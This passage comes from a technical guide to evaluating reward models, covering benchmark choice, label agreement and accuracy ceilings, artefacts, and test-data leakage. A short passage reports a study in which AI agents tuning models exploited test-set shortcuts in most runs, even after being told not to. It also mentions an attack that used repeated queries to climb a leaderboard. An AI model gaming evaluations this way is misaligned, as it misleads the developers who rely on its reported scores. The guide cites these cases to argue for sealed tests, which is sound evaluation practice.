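Much of the apparent contradiction between the two columns comes from which models they include. The 17 models include three very poor ones that the researchers deliberately trained on flipped labels. Almost any benchmark will put such models at the bottom, and this alone produces a high correlation. For RewardBench 2 and PPE human preference, the correlation is 0.89 across all 17 models and about 0.46 without the three poor ones.

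The first column is closer to the choice most developers face, since they compare several decent models and already know to reject a broken one. Its correlations are still imprecise. Even if the 24 models were independent, a correlation of 0.42 would be compatible with true values from roughly 0 to 0.7, and many of them are closely related. One unusual model can also change the results. Leaving out QRM-Gemma-2-27B raises the correlation with RMB from 0.05 to 0.19 and that with PPE human preference from −0.03 to 0.17. The figures suggest that RewardBench and RewardBench 2 largely agree about public models, but that a high RewardBench score does little to predict how a model will do on PPE human preference or RMB.

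### The highest published scores

Malik and colleagues reported the highest RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b followed with 82.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model not specially trained as a judge, scored 79.5. Liu and colleagues reported 86.5 for an experimental Skywork model trained on more data. That model also had the highest score in their paper on five other sets: 97.8 on RewardBench, 96.0 on RM-Bench, 89.3 on RMB, 87.2 on PPE correctness and 79.8 on PPE human preference. On JudgeBench it scored 83.4, behind OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting.

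Precise instruction following left the most room for improvement. The experimental Skywork model scored 67.8% on it, compared with 99.2% on Focus. These results date from 2025, and developers have since released many stronger language models, so anyone claiming a record should check the current leaderboards. Most of the Skywork figures come from the model's own developers, who trained it on tens of millions of pairs from public sources.

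### Legal questions

General evaluation sets contain few questions that require professional knowledge. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) contains 1,331 preference pairs on Chinese law. The tasks range from reciting statutes to predicting criminal sentences and drafting indictments.

The researchers collected legal queries with reference answers and had about 30 language models respond to them. Legal annotators wrote scoring criteria for the queries. The researchers used fixed rules to score tasks with checkable answers, such as sentencing predictions, and had a language model apply the criteria to the rest. A response could be the chosen one in a pair only if it ranked in the top half and scored at least 10% higher than the rejected one. A human annotator then checked each pair, and the researchers kept only those where the annotator agreed with the automatic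 score. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may also remove difficult cases on which lawyers and language models disagree. In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time when they could declare ties.

Zero-shot judges did best. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86.9% and GPT-5.5 reached 83.7%, while the best model with special training as a judge reached 78.3%. The order of some reward models was also the reverse of what a general set would suggest:

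| Model | RewardBench 2 | LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.1 |

The two models have the same developers and training data, so the difference is probably due to the language models they started from. Qwen's strength in Chinese is a plausible explanation, although Huang and colleagues did not test it. The model with the higher RewardBench 2 score would have been the worse choice for a Chinese law firm.

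Huang and colleagues also tried to train a better legal judge. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%. After training on about 39,000 legal pairs, a generative version scored 79.0%, but a scalar version scored only 73.0%. Giving the untrained model the reference answer raised its accuracy to 82.3%, higher than either trained version. This requires reference answers, which are more common in law than in ordinary conversation.

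### Individual users' preferences

Another gap in the general sets is that their labels rank responses the same way for every user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response suits one particular user. The questions, about the arts, lifestyle and society, come from a dataset that records what each user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses, given the user's wishes each time and instructed to satisfy them in the chosen response and avoid them in the rejected one.

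Five annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5. On the users' personal criteria, the chosen responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 in each subject area and the rejected ones about 1.5. The two were much closer in general quality, but helpfulness still averaged 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen responses and 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones, so a reward model could get some pairs right just by preferring the more helpful answer.

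Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 75.9% on the lifestyle questions, and its accuracy over all three subject areas was about 75%. By default, Ma and colleagues gave the reward models no user profiles, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use them and did worse with them. Without a profile, a model can only guess what a person wants from what people usually want, so the standard score mostly measures how well general preferences match individual ones. A developer of a personalised product should also run the test with user profiles in the form the product will supply.

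The ranking on the personalised pairs again differs from the ranking on the general sets. internlm2-7b-reward scored 53.4 on RewardBench 2, more than 30 points below Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, but was about 3 points ahead of it on the personalised pairs.

### When a general set is not enough

The legal and personalised results suggest looking for a specialised set whenever the reward model will judge something that the general sets rarely contain, such as a professional field, a language other than English, images or very long documents as input, or an agent's actions on a computer. Huang and colleagues list several specialised sets, including Multimodal RewardBench for images, RAG-RewardBench for answers based on retrieved documents, and Agent-RewardBench for agents. M-RewardBench translates the task into other languages, and ReWordBench tests whether typing errors and paraphrases change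 a model's judgement.

A specialised evaluation set may not suit the developer's task, even if its name suggests that it does. LegalRewardBench, for example, would give a British law firm little information about how well a model judges advice on English contracts. Before adopting such a set, the developer should read 50 of its pairs and check whether the firm's experts would choose the same responses for the same reasons. If they often would not, a few hundred pairs labelled by those experts will be more useful.

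### Assembling a small suite

Four or five sets are enough for most projects, provided that each could reveal a problem the others would miss:

1. **The developer's own test set.** It is the closest match to the prompts and responses that the reward model will score.
2. **RewardBench 2.** It covers several skills, has mostly checkable labels and still leaves room for improvement.
3. **PPE human preference.** Its scores correlate with those of RewardBench 2 at only 0.04 across the 24 public models, or 0.31 without QRM-Gemma-2-27B, so it adds information. With 16,038 pairs, its margin of error is also less than one percentage point.
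4. **A test of the most likely weakness.** For a model that may reward polished writing, this could be the hard level of RM-Bench. For one that will judge difficult reasoning, it could be JudgeBench.
5. **A specialised set.** This is necessary only if the reward model will work in a field, language or format that the other sets do not cover.

Evaluators can keep RewardBench in the suite for comparison with older models, but they should not use it to decide which model is better. Computing time is rarely a reason to leave out a set, since Malik and colleagues needed about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter model.

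The developer should choose the suite before training and write down what each set is for. If the developer uses RewardBench 2 to pick a checkpoint, for example, the final claim about general ability has to be based on a different set.

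## Checking the labels and finding the highest accuracy they allow

Any set of preference pairs contains some labels that are mistakes and some that another reasonable person would have reversed. Both kinds lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect reward model. Before measuring a model, the developer should therefore find out how reliable the held-out labels are and what accuracy a perfect model could reach on them.

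Wrong labels also make improvements look smaller. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, and training raises a model's true accuracy from 70% to 80%. The measured accuracy before training is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, because a mistake counts as correct when it matches a wrong label. After training it is 74%, so a gain of 10 percentage points looks like 8. Even a small share of wrong test labels distorts measured accuracy, whereas some wrong labels in the training data seem to do little harm. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping training labels had little effect on performance up to a point.

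### Labelling a sample again

The basic check is to have at least two annotators relabel a random sample of the pairs without seeing the original labels or each other's. The developer should shuffle the order of the two responses in each pair and let annotators report that they cannot choose, because otherwise they will guess.

Raw agreement, A, is the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same response. Two people who guess will agree on about half the pairs, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

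κ = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each annotator chooses the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. If each chose the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and 73% agreement would give a kappa of 0.16.

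With a sample of 300 pairs, the margin of error on an agreement of 73% is about 5 percentage points.

Researchers often publish agreement figures for data they have already cleaned. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five ratings for each pair. They kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded pairs on which those three differed by more than 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. They report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Because the cleaning had removed much of the disagreement, this figure measures how consistent the released ratings are, not how often two ordinary annotators would agree.

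### Using a reward model to find doubtful labels

A check that takes less work is to run an existing reward model and look at the pairs where its preference differs from the label. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) did this with five open preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. In four of them, the reward model's preference matched the label on only 70–80% of pairs. They suggest that some of the original choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses. A dataset of code pairs had fewer mismatches, perhaps because faults such as syntax errors are easier to see.

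However, the reward model may be wrong rather than the label. Liu and colleagues had people judge pairs whose labels various reward models would have reversed. People agreed with only 57% of the reversals by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, but with 92% of those by a combination of two reward models from the researchers' own labelling project. A conflict between a label and an ordinary reward model is therefore a reason to have a person check the pair, but not to change the label automatically.

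Rechecking only the pairs where the reward model and the label conflict will also bias the test set in favour of that model and related ones. It will remove many of the label errors that the model doesn't share, but leave the shared errors in place. Rechecking a random sample of the remaining pairs gives an estimate of how many shared errors there are.

### Gold labels

When two annotators disagree, a more expert person can examine the pair and decide on a label, called an adjudicated label or gold label. Adjudication works best when there is a fact to establish, such as whether a program runs. If the annotators disagree about which of two poems is more moving, the expert only adds a third opinion.

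For this reason, the developer should store the individual votes along with the gold label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a single combined label discards essential information in subjective tasks such as recognising emotions.

### Ties and near-ties

Annotators make the most mistakes when two responses are about equally good. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates this by setting the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true difference in quality and β is the annotator's reliability. With β = 1, the label is correct 95% of the time when Δ = 3, but only 55% of the time when Δ = 0.2.

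Forcing annotators to choose between equally good responses adds labels that are close to coin tosses. If 20% of a test set consists of true ties with random labels, even a perfect model can reach only 90% accuracy. Dropping the ties avoids this, and Wang and colleagues left them out when training their reward models. But a test set without ties can't show whether a model gives very different scores to equally good responses. It is better to keep the ties as a separate group, leave them out of pairwise accuracy, and check that the model's score differences are much smaller on ties than on clear pairs.

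Graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "much better", make near-ties easier to find. They can also improve training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained on them became less confident when preferences were subtle.

But the grades may not mean the same thing to every group of annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from another, who labelled the multilingual pairs, hedged much more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their annotators differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which would have made the responses more alike.

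### Deriving the label ceiling

The label ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach on a set, given the disagreement in its labels. It can be considerably higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, because either annotator may make a mistake, while an ideal model would always choose the response that most people prefer.

The derivation assumes that annotators from one pool independently choose between two responses, and that each test label comes from one annotator in that pool. For each pair, let p be the share of the pool that prefers the more popular response, so p is between 0.5 and 1. The best possible model chooses the more popular response, so it matches a random annotator's label with probability p. The label ceiling is the average of p over all pairs.

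The developer cannot observe p directly but can measure agreement. Two annotators agree on a pair if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². It helps to write m = 2p − 1 for the margin of preference, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. Then

ceiling = (1 + average of m) / 2

A = (1 + average of m²) / 2

The measured agreement therefore reveals that the average of m² is 2A − 1. Since m is never more than 1, m² is never larger than m, so the average of m is at least 2A − 1 and the ceiling is at least A. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of m is at most √(2A − 1). Together, these limits give

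A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites an agreement of 73% for general instructions. With A = 0.73, the upper limit is (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 0.84, so the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%. Each end corresponds to a different pattern of disagreement:

| Pattern | What it looks like when A = 0.73 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| People agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest | 46% of pairs are unanimous and 54% are even splits | 73% |
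| People disagree to the same extent on every pair | On each pair, 84% of people prefer the popular response | 84% |

Real differences in taste and true ties push the ceiling towards the lower end, while careless mistakes spread evenly over the pairs push it towards the upper end. Collecting more votes helps only with mistakes. If each test label were the majority of three votes, the ceiling in this example would lie between 73% and 93%. It would stay at 73% in the first pattern because the majority of three 50/50 votes is still equally likely to go either way.

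The range depends on the assumptions behind it. Agreement among trained experts does not set the limit for accuracy on labels from the public, and people selected by the same screening test, like InstructGPT's labellers, may agree with each other more than users would. A model could also exceed the ceiling if it had clues about who labelled each pair.

### Finding where in the range a set lies

With two options, the developer needs at least four votes per pair to narrow the range. Three votes are either unanimous or split 2–1, so the share of unanimous pairs is always (3A − 1)/2, whatever the pattern of disagreement. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, could use three-way agreement to check its assumption of uniform errors because its annotators had three options.

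Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated designs, which allows such a comparison. Two designers agreed on an average of 57.6% of pairs, a figure that follows from the published splits. The ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is therefore between 58% and 69%. The table compares the actual splits with those that each pattern would produce:

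| Votes | Actual share of pairs | Unanimity or even splits | Same disagreement on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 20.5% | 16.5% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 26.5% | 38.6% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 53.0% | 44.9% |

The actual splits are closer to the last column, so the ceiling is probably nearer 69%.

Zhu and colleagues give a higher ceiling, 74.1%, which they describe as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four. But their formula takes the share of all five votes that went to the winner, so each designer's own vote helps to decide the majority. Five raters choosing at random would average 68.75% on this measure, not the 62.5% given in the paper, which is the probability of a 3–2 split. Excluding each designer's own vote and counting 2–2 ties as half lowers the designers' agreement with the majority to about 60%.

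Their second estimate, 76.7%, treats every 4–1 majority as a real preference and has the same weakness. They conclude that any accuracy above 78% is suspect. That threshold may be too strict for a test that labels each pair by the majority of five votes, where the highest achievable accuracy could be as high as 83%.

### Older sets and their supposed ceilings

Lambert and colleagues wrote that older validation sets, such as Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and OpenAI's summaries, have accuracy ceilings of 60–70% because annotators disagree. If those percentages are rates of agreement between annotators, they are the lowest the ceilings could be. With 60% agreement, the ceiling could be as high as 72%, and with 70% agreement, it could be as high as 82%.

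Among the leading models in the RewardBench paper, the best average on older sets was 75.3%. This is a reason not to treat 70% as a limit, although it does not disprove the claim, because the average covers four sets and some may have clearer labels. Similarly, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues nearly matched the labellers' agreement of 66.9% on news summaries, but the ceiling there could have been as high as 79%.

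### What happens when contested pairs are dropped

Many developers keep only the pairs on which all annotators agree. With A = 0.73 and three votes per pair, this rule would discard about 40% of the pairs and raise the accuracy ceiling from 73–84% to 89–99%. The same reward model would also score higher on the remaining pairs.

Accuracy on the remaining, unanimous pairs estimates how often the model is right when people agree, whereas accuracy on all pairs estimates how often it predicts one person's choice. Testing on unanimous pairs is useful for finding serious errors, but it is a poor measure of how well the model judges tone, humour or the right amount of detail, where people often disagree. Dropping the other pairs also removes most evidence of what minorities prefer, along with many close comparisons, which are common when both responses come from the same policy.

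Three annotators choosing at random between two responses will all agree a quarter of the time, so keeping only the unanimous pairs still leaves some with no clear preference.

The best solution is to keep the contested pairs and report accuracy separately for each level of agreement, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. If training raises accuracy on the unanimous pairs but accuracy on the 3–2 splits stays near 50%, the model may have learned almost everything it can from the labels.

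### Artefacts that give the answer away

Even when the labels are correct, a high score can mislead an evaluator. If the chosen responses share a superficial feature, which researchers call an artefact, a reward model can score well by detecting it.

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models because it was saturated and contained artefacts. In its mathematics pairs, the chosen responses put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a model could learn to prefer boxes without checking any mathematics. GPT-4 also labelled some of the difficult chat pairs, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

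They recommended RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, the two sets on which they reported record scores for their own models. They therefore have a reason to favor these sets, but anyone can check the boxed answers by reading the pairs.

Which model wrote each response can also be an artefact. In RewardBench's Chat section, 290 of the 358 pairs come from three fixed match-ups, such as Llama 2 Chat 70B against Guanaco 13B. A reward model that recognised the stronger model's style could get all 290 right.

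A developer's own data has a similar problem if one language model labelled both the training and the test pairs. High accuracy then shows that the reward model has learned to imitate that model's labels, including the mistakes. Having people label a few hundred of the test pairs would reveal this, because accuracy would be much lower on the human labels.

### Simple tests for artefacts

The easiest test is to compare the reward model with a predictor that always picks the longer response. Suppose this predictor gets 64% of a test set right and a trained reward model gets 66%. The reward model may have learned little besides length. To find out, the developer can split the test set by whether the chosen response is the longer one and measure accuracy on each part. If the reward model's 66% comes from 85% accuracy where the chosen response is longer and 32% where it is shorter, the model relies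 heavily on length.

The same idea works for other features. A predictor could count headings, lists and boxed answers, or use only the identity of the model that wrote each response. The developer should fit these predictors on the training pairs and test them on the held-out pairs. A high score sets a baseline that the reward model should clearly beat, but it does not prove that the labels are wrong, because longer answers can be better.

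Same-style pairs test the reward model more directly. Wang and colleagues compared two reward models on RM-Bench, which has concise and verbose versions of its right and wrong responses. They had trained one model on English pairs and the other on multilingual pairs, starting from the same language model:

| Comparison | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Concise right answer against concise wrong answer | 84.6% | 84.7% |
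| Concise right answer against verbose wrong answer | 59.8% | 78.3% |

The English and multilingual models were equally accurate when length could not help or mislead them. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell by almost 25 percentage points and the multilingual model's by only about 6. Markdown formatting had a smaller effect on both.

Some apparent artefacts reflect the annotators' instructions. Wang and colleagues asked the people who labelled code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on those pairs scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, which test only correctness. The low score doesn't necessarily mean the labels were wrong, because they also reflected comments and style.

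### Strict labelling in practice: Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues labeled data for Skywork-Reward-V2 with an unusually strict procedure. For each pair, language models first generated a task category, ratings of how objective and how controversial the choice was, a list of desirable qualities, and a guideline for judging that pair. In a check of 500 items, people accepted 96.2% of the categories, 90.6% of the controversy ratings and 87.4% of the objectivity ratings.

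Human annotators then judged the pairs using this information and a written protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult leading language models but could not rely on them entirely, and they made the final decision themselves. The team prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs the annotators could not decide.

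To find out which parts of the procedure helped, the researchers had the same annotators label three similar subsets in different ways. They trained a reward model with each and compared average benchmark scores:

| Labelling method | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With the proposed qualities and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
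| Full protocol with outside tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Models trained on the three subsets before relabelling differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. The gain from the full protocol is much larger than that.

The researchers also relabelled their gold data in several ways. People without language-model tools matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%. Language models given similar human-labelled pairs as examples matched 93% and 84%. Those examples came from the same gold data, and people using similar tools and guidelines had produced the gold labels, so these figures do not show that the last method is more accurate than people.

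Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines make annotators' labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. A test set labeled this way would measure agreement with the guidelines more than agreement with users.

The researchers used their carefully labelled gold set to choose checkpoints and to find the kinds of pairs their model needed for further training, so it was a development set rather than a test set. Labelling a separate test set would have added little to the cost. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each, so 2,000 test pairs would have taken about a week and cost between $200 and $1,400.

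## Checking that test data has not leaked into training

Accurate test labels do not help if the reward model has already learned from the test pairs or close copies of them. This can easily happen by accident. Splitting by prompt prevents it within the developer's own data, but most developers also add public datasets, start from a language model trained on much of the web, and look at the same test results many times.

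### How test data gets into training

The simplest leak is a test prompt that also appears in the training data. A developer can introduce one without downloading the test, because public datasets reuse one another's prompts. Lambert lists several overlaps found during work on Tulu 3, an open family of language models. One was between UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024) warned that some developers might have trained models directly on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two of RewardBench's sources.

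Leaked test data may also be reworded or translated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two Nvidia language models, describes benchmark prompts that reappeared in RLHF prompt collections in Chinese, Polish and other languages. One was a well-known puzzle about travelling a short distance, with the distance changed from 500 metres to 50.

The test data may have been in the huge amount of text used to pretrain the language model underneath the reward model. Cleaning the preference data does not fix this. A developer who repeatedly makes decisions based on one held-out set also gradually fits the model to that set, even if no test pair ever enters the training data.

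### Leaked prompts and leaked pairs

A leaked prompt usually does much less damage than a leaked pair with its label:

| What the training data contains | What the reward model can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The test prompt with other responses | What a good answer to this prompt looks like, which helps most if there is one right answer |
| The prompt and one of the test responses | Whether to score that response high or low |
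| The whole pair with the same label | The answer to the test item |
| The whole pair with the opposite label | The wrong answer, which lowers the measured accuracy |

Contamination checks often compare only prompts. The Nemotron check, for example, cannot detect leaks from reused answers. A developer with preference data should also search the training data for the test responses and record, for each matched prompt, whether the responses and the label match too.

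### How to search for overlap

1. Normalise the text. Convert everything to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and delete any instructions that a dataset repeats in every prompt. Then look for exact matches.
2. Match n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words.
3. Compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find passages that are similar in content but not in wording.
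4. Read the matches and decide which are real copies.

*Tulu 3* used 8-grams, and many developers still do, but one shared 8-gram proves little. In *SRPO* (2026), a search flagged three 8-grams in a mathematics test, and all three were common phrases such as "find the value of x such that". *Rufus-Air* (2026) used a stricter rule. It took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each test item and dropped a training example if it contained at least half of them. Longer n-grams also produce fewer false matches, which is why *Tmax* (2026) used 13-grams. But a prompt with fewer than n words has no n-grams. "How long should I boil an egg?" has seven words, so an 8-gram search would not find it, although exact matching would.

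N-gram matching also misses paraphrases and translations, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) acknowledges. To measure how much it misses, the Nemotron researchers altered every question in a benchmark in 13 ways, from typing errors to translation, so they knew which matches each method should find. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, n-gram matching found 26.3% of the altered questions and embeddings found 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, asked whether each training text would give an unfair advantage, found 87.5%. None of the three methods flagged any of 731 questions from another programming benchmark.

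Together, the methods found 97% of the paraphrases and 95% of the translations, but only 74% of the questions that a language model had rewritten in more general terms. On GPQA Diamond, which has short science questions, they found 79% of the translations and 65% of the generalised questions. The methods may work better than these figures suggest, since some alterations left too little of the original question to recognise. However, using a language model to compare every training text with every test item would take far too much computation. The Nemotron pipeline therefore uses the model to check only pairs with similar n-grams or embeddings, so it misses any copy that neither measure picks up.

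What counts as a copy depends on the task. Writing prompts share a lot of generic wording, so *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) required either an exact match, or overlapping n-grams plus a shared detail such as a quoted title. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts. A developer should read every match if there are a few dozen, or a random sample if there are thousands. They should also read some pairs just below the threshold, though reading won't reveal copies that no search returned.

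It is usually better to remove the copies from the training data than from the test, because a score on a shortened public test is not comparable with published scores. After training, the developer can still compare scores on the full test with scores on a version without the matched items. In *IronLLM* (2026), most scores differed by less than 2.5 points between the two versions, and several were slightly higher on the cleaned version. Such differences are hard to interpret because the matched items may simply be easier or harder than the rest.

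### The Skywork-Reward case

In September 2024, Skywork AI released a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on it, described in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The larger model took first place on RewardBench. According to the blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Nathan Lambert then showed that the dataset overlapped with the benchmark. The RewardBench team told the Skywork researchers that about 5,000 prompts might be affected.

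These prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its creators gave Llama 3.1 405B Instruct only the opening of a conversation, so the model generated both the user's request and the responses. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them, but the cause remained unclear.

The researchers ran a script from the RewardBench team that looked for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words, and they removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs. They also checked two other widely used datasets:

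| Dataset | Training prompts that match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 80K, before cleaning | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork-Reward 80K, after cleaning | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

Many other reward models on the leaderboard had trained on Preference 700K or Nectar, so their scores were in doubt as well as Skywork's. The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%, because 460 still matched training prompts from other sources. Liu and colleagues considered the remaining matches minor and probably harmless.

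They then retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 pairs. If the leak had inflated the original scores, the new ones should have been lower. Instead, both overall scores rose:

| RewardBench section | 8B model, before and after cleaning | 27B model, before and after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.5 → 93.1 | 93.8 → 94.3 |
| Chat | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
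| Safety | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |

Removing all the matched prompts, including the leftovers, gave almost the same results.

### Why the scores may have risen

The retraining makes it unlikely that the leaked prompts had raised the overall scores by much. It does not show that training on test data is harmless, because only prompts are known to have leaked, not labelled pairs. Llama wrote new responses to those prompts, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the labels. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's, in which case removing them would raise the score. They left examining the pairs to future work.

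The gains of 0.5 and 0.6 points could also be due to chance, since they are no larger than the differences between models trained on similar subsets of data for Skywork-Reward-V2. The smaller model's drop of 1.1 points on Chat amounts to four of 358 pairs. The researchers also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the retraining, which may have contributed to the gains if they had not done so in the original training.

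A more informative test would compare accuracy before and after cleaning on the 213 RewardBench prompts whose matches were removed from the training data. If the leak had helped, accuracy on those prompts should fall relative to the rest, which section averages cannot show. This test would still miss any exposure of the base model to the prompts. The smaller Skywork model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a relative of the model suspected of having memorised them, and cleaning the preference data would not undo any memorisation in the base model.

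### How repeated use spoils a held-out set

The more checkpoints a developer compares on the same test pairs, the more the best score tends to overstate that checkpoint's true accuracy. If 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, the best score on 1,000 pairs will be about 72.7% on average. Real checkpoints share many of their errors, which makes the excess smaller, but it can build up over months of selecting checkpoints on the same pairs.

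Scores alone can reveal the labels. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses for 1,000 pairs, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each pair. The combined answers will be right about 60% of the time on this test and 50% on any other. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that used repeated queries to climb a public leaderboard.

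Ordinary research can have a milder version of the same effect. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions on RewardBench for the first Skywork models and concluded that the standard one was best, with a score of 93.8 against 93.7 for the runner-up. Further filtering of the data later raised the larger model's score to 96.8. The researchers said it was unclear whether such high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward model.

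The gold set used as a development set for Skywork-Reward-V2 influenced almost every stage of training. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues searched for new training pairs similar to the gold pairs that were difficult for the model. They retrieved eight for each gold pair the model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. Gold pairs also served as examples for the language models that labelled the new data, and a separate reward model trained on the human-verified labels helped filter millions more pairs. The researchers based their final claims on public benchmarks and used a separate human-labelled set only for sanity checks.

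Developers can protect themselves in several ways:

- Seal a final test set. Somebody outside the project should keep the labels and score the finished model once.
- Collect fresh pairs after the training data and settings are final. No earlier decision can have depended on them.
- Log every use of a held-out set, with the date, the model version, the result and any decision that followed. The log shows whether the set can still serve as a test set.

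A sealed test is especially important if AI agents tune the model. Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents synthetic prediction tasks with optional shortcuts, such as near-duplicates of test items in the training data. The shortcuts raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as cheating, and the false gains on the public test were much larger in those runs. Telling the agents not to use the shortcuts lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

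### What the base model has already seen

Few developers know exactly what data their base model was pretrained on. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches open text collections for benchmark items. A match shows that the test has circulated, but not that a particular model trained on it, unless that model's training data is public. Another warning sign, according to Lambert, is a benchmark score that improves when developers train the model with random rewards, which should happen only with certain kinds of contamination.

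A simpler precaution is to choose test sets by release date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained generative reward models from base models released in January 2025. They excluded RewardBench, RM-Bench, PPE, JudgeBench, RMB and MT-Bench, all released in October 2024 or earlier. The seven test sets they used were released between December 2024 and October 2025.

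Using evaluation sets released after the base model lowers the risk of leakage but doesn't remove it, since a new benchmark can reuse old prompts, as RewardBench did. It also doesn't prevent overlap with the preference data. HelpSteer3 and LitBench supplied both training and evaluation data in this study, so the results on them are in-distribution even with separate splits. Nor did the precaution cover every model in the comparison. GPT-5, which the researchers tested as a zero-shot judge, dates from August 2025, later than six of the seven sets. The precaution also goes out of date quickly, since a base model released in 2026 may have been trained on RewardBench 2, which dates from June 2025.

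Huo and colleagues built their benchmark from the validation splits of existing datasets, because developers normally leave those out of training. This makes leakage through preference data less likely, but pretraining text scraped from the web may still include those splits.

### How a leak distorts the measured gain

Leaked test pairs can make training look more or less effective than it was, depending on when the model saw them. Suppose training raises a generative reward model's true accuracy from 60% to 70%, a fifth of the test pairs have leaked, and the model gets 95% of those right once it has seen them. If the model first saw them during this training, its measured accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, which overstates the 10-point gain. If it had already seen them before this training, its measured accuracy rises only from 67% to 75%, which understates the gain.

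| Where the pairs leaked | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Into the preference data | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Into pretraining | 67% | 75% | 8 points |

If test data leaks into the preference data used for training, it inflates only the score after training and exaggerates the gain. Test data seen in pretraining inflates the scores both before and after, which hides part of the gain because the model had already learned the leaked answers.

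A scalar reward model starts with a randomly initialized head, so its accuracy before training is close to 50% even if the base model has seen the test data. Training the head may then let the reward model use what the base model memorized, which would raise only the score after training and make the gain look too large.

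## Measuring the starting point before training

The gain from training depends on the starting point as much as on the trained model. The obvious starting point is the model's accuracy on the held-out pairs just before training, but what that number means depends on the kind of reward model:

| What the developer starts from | Accuracy before training | What a gain over it shows |
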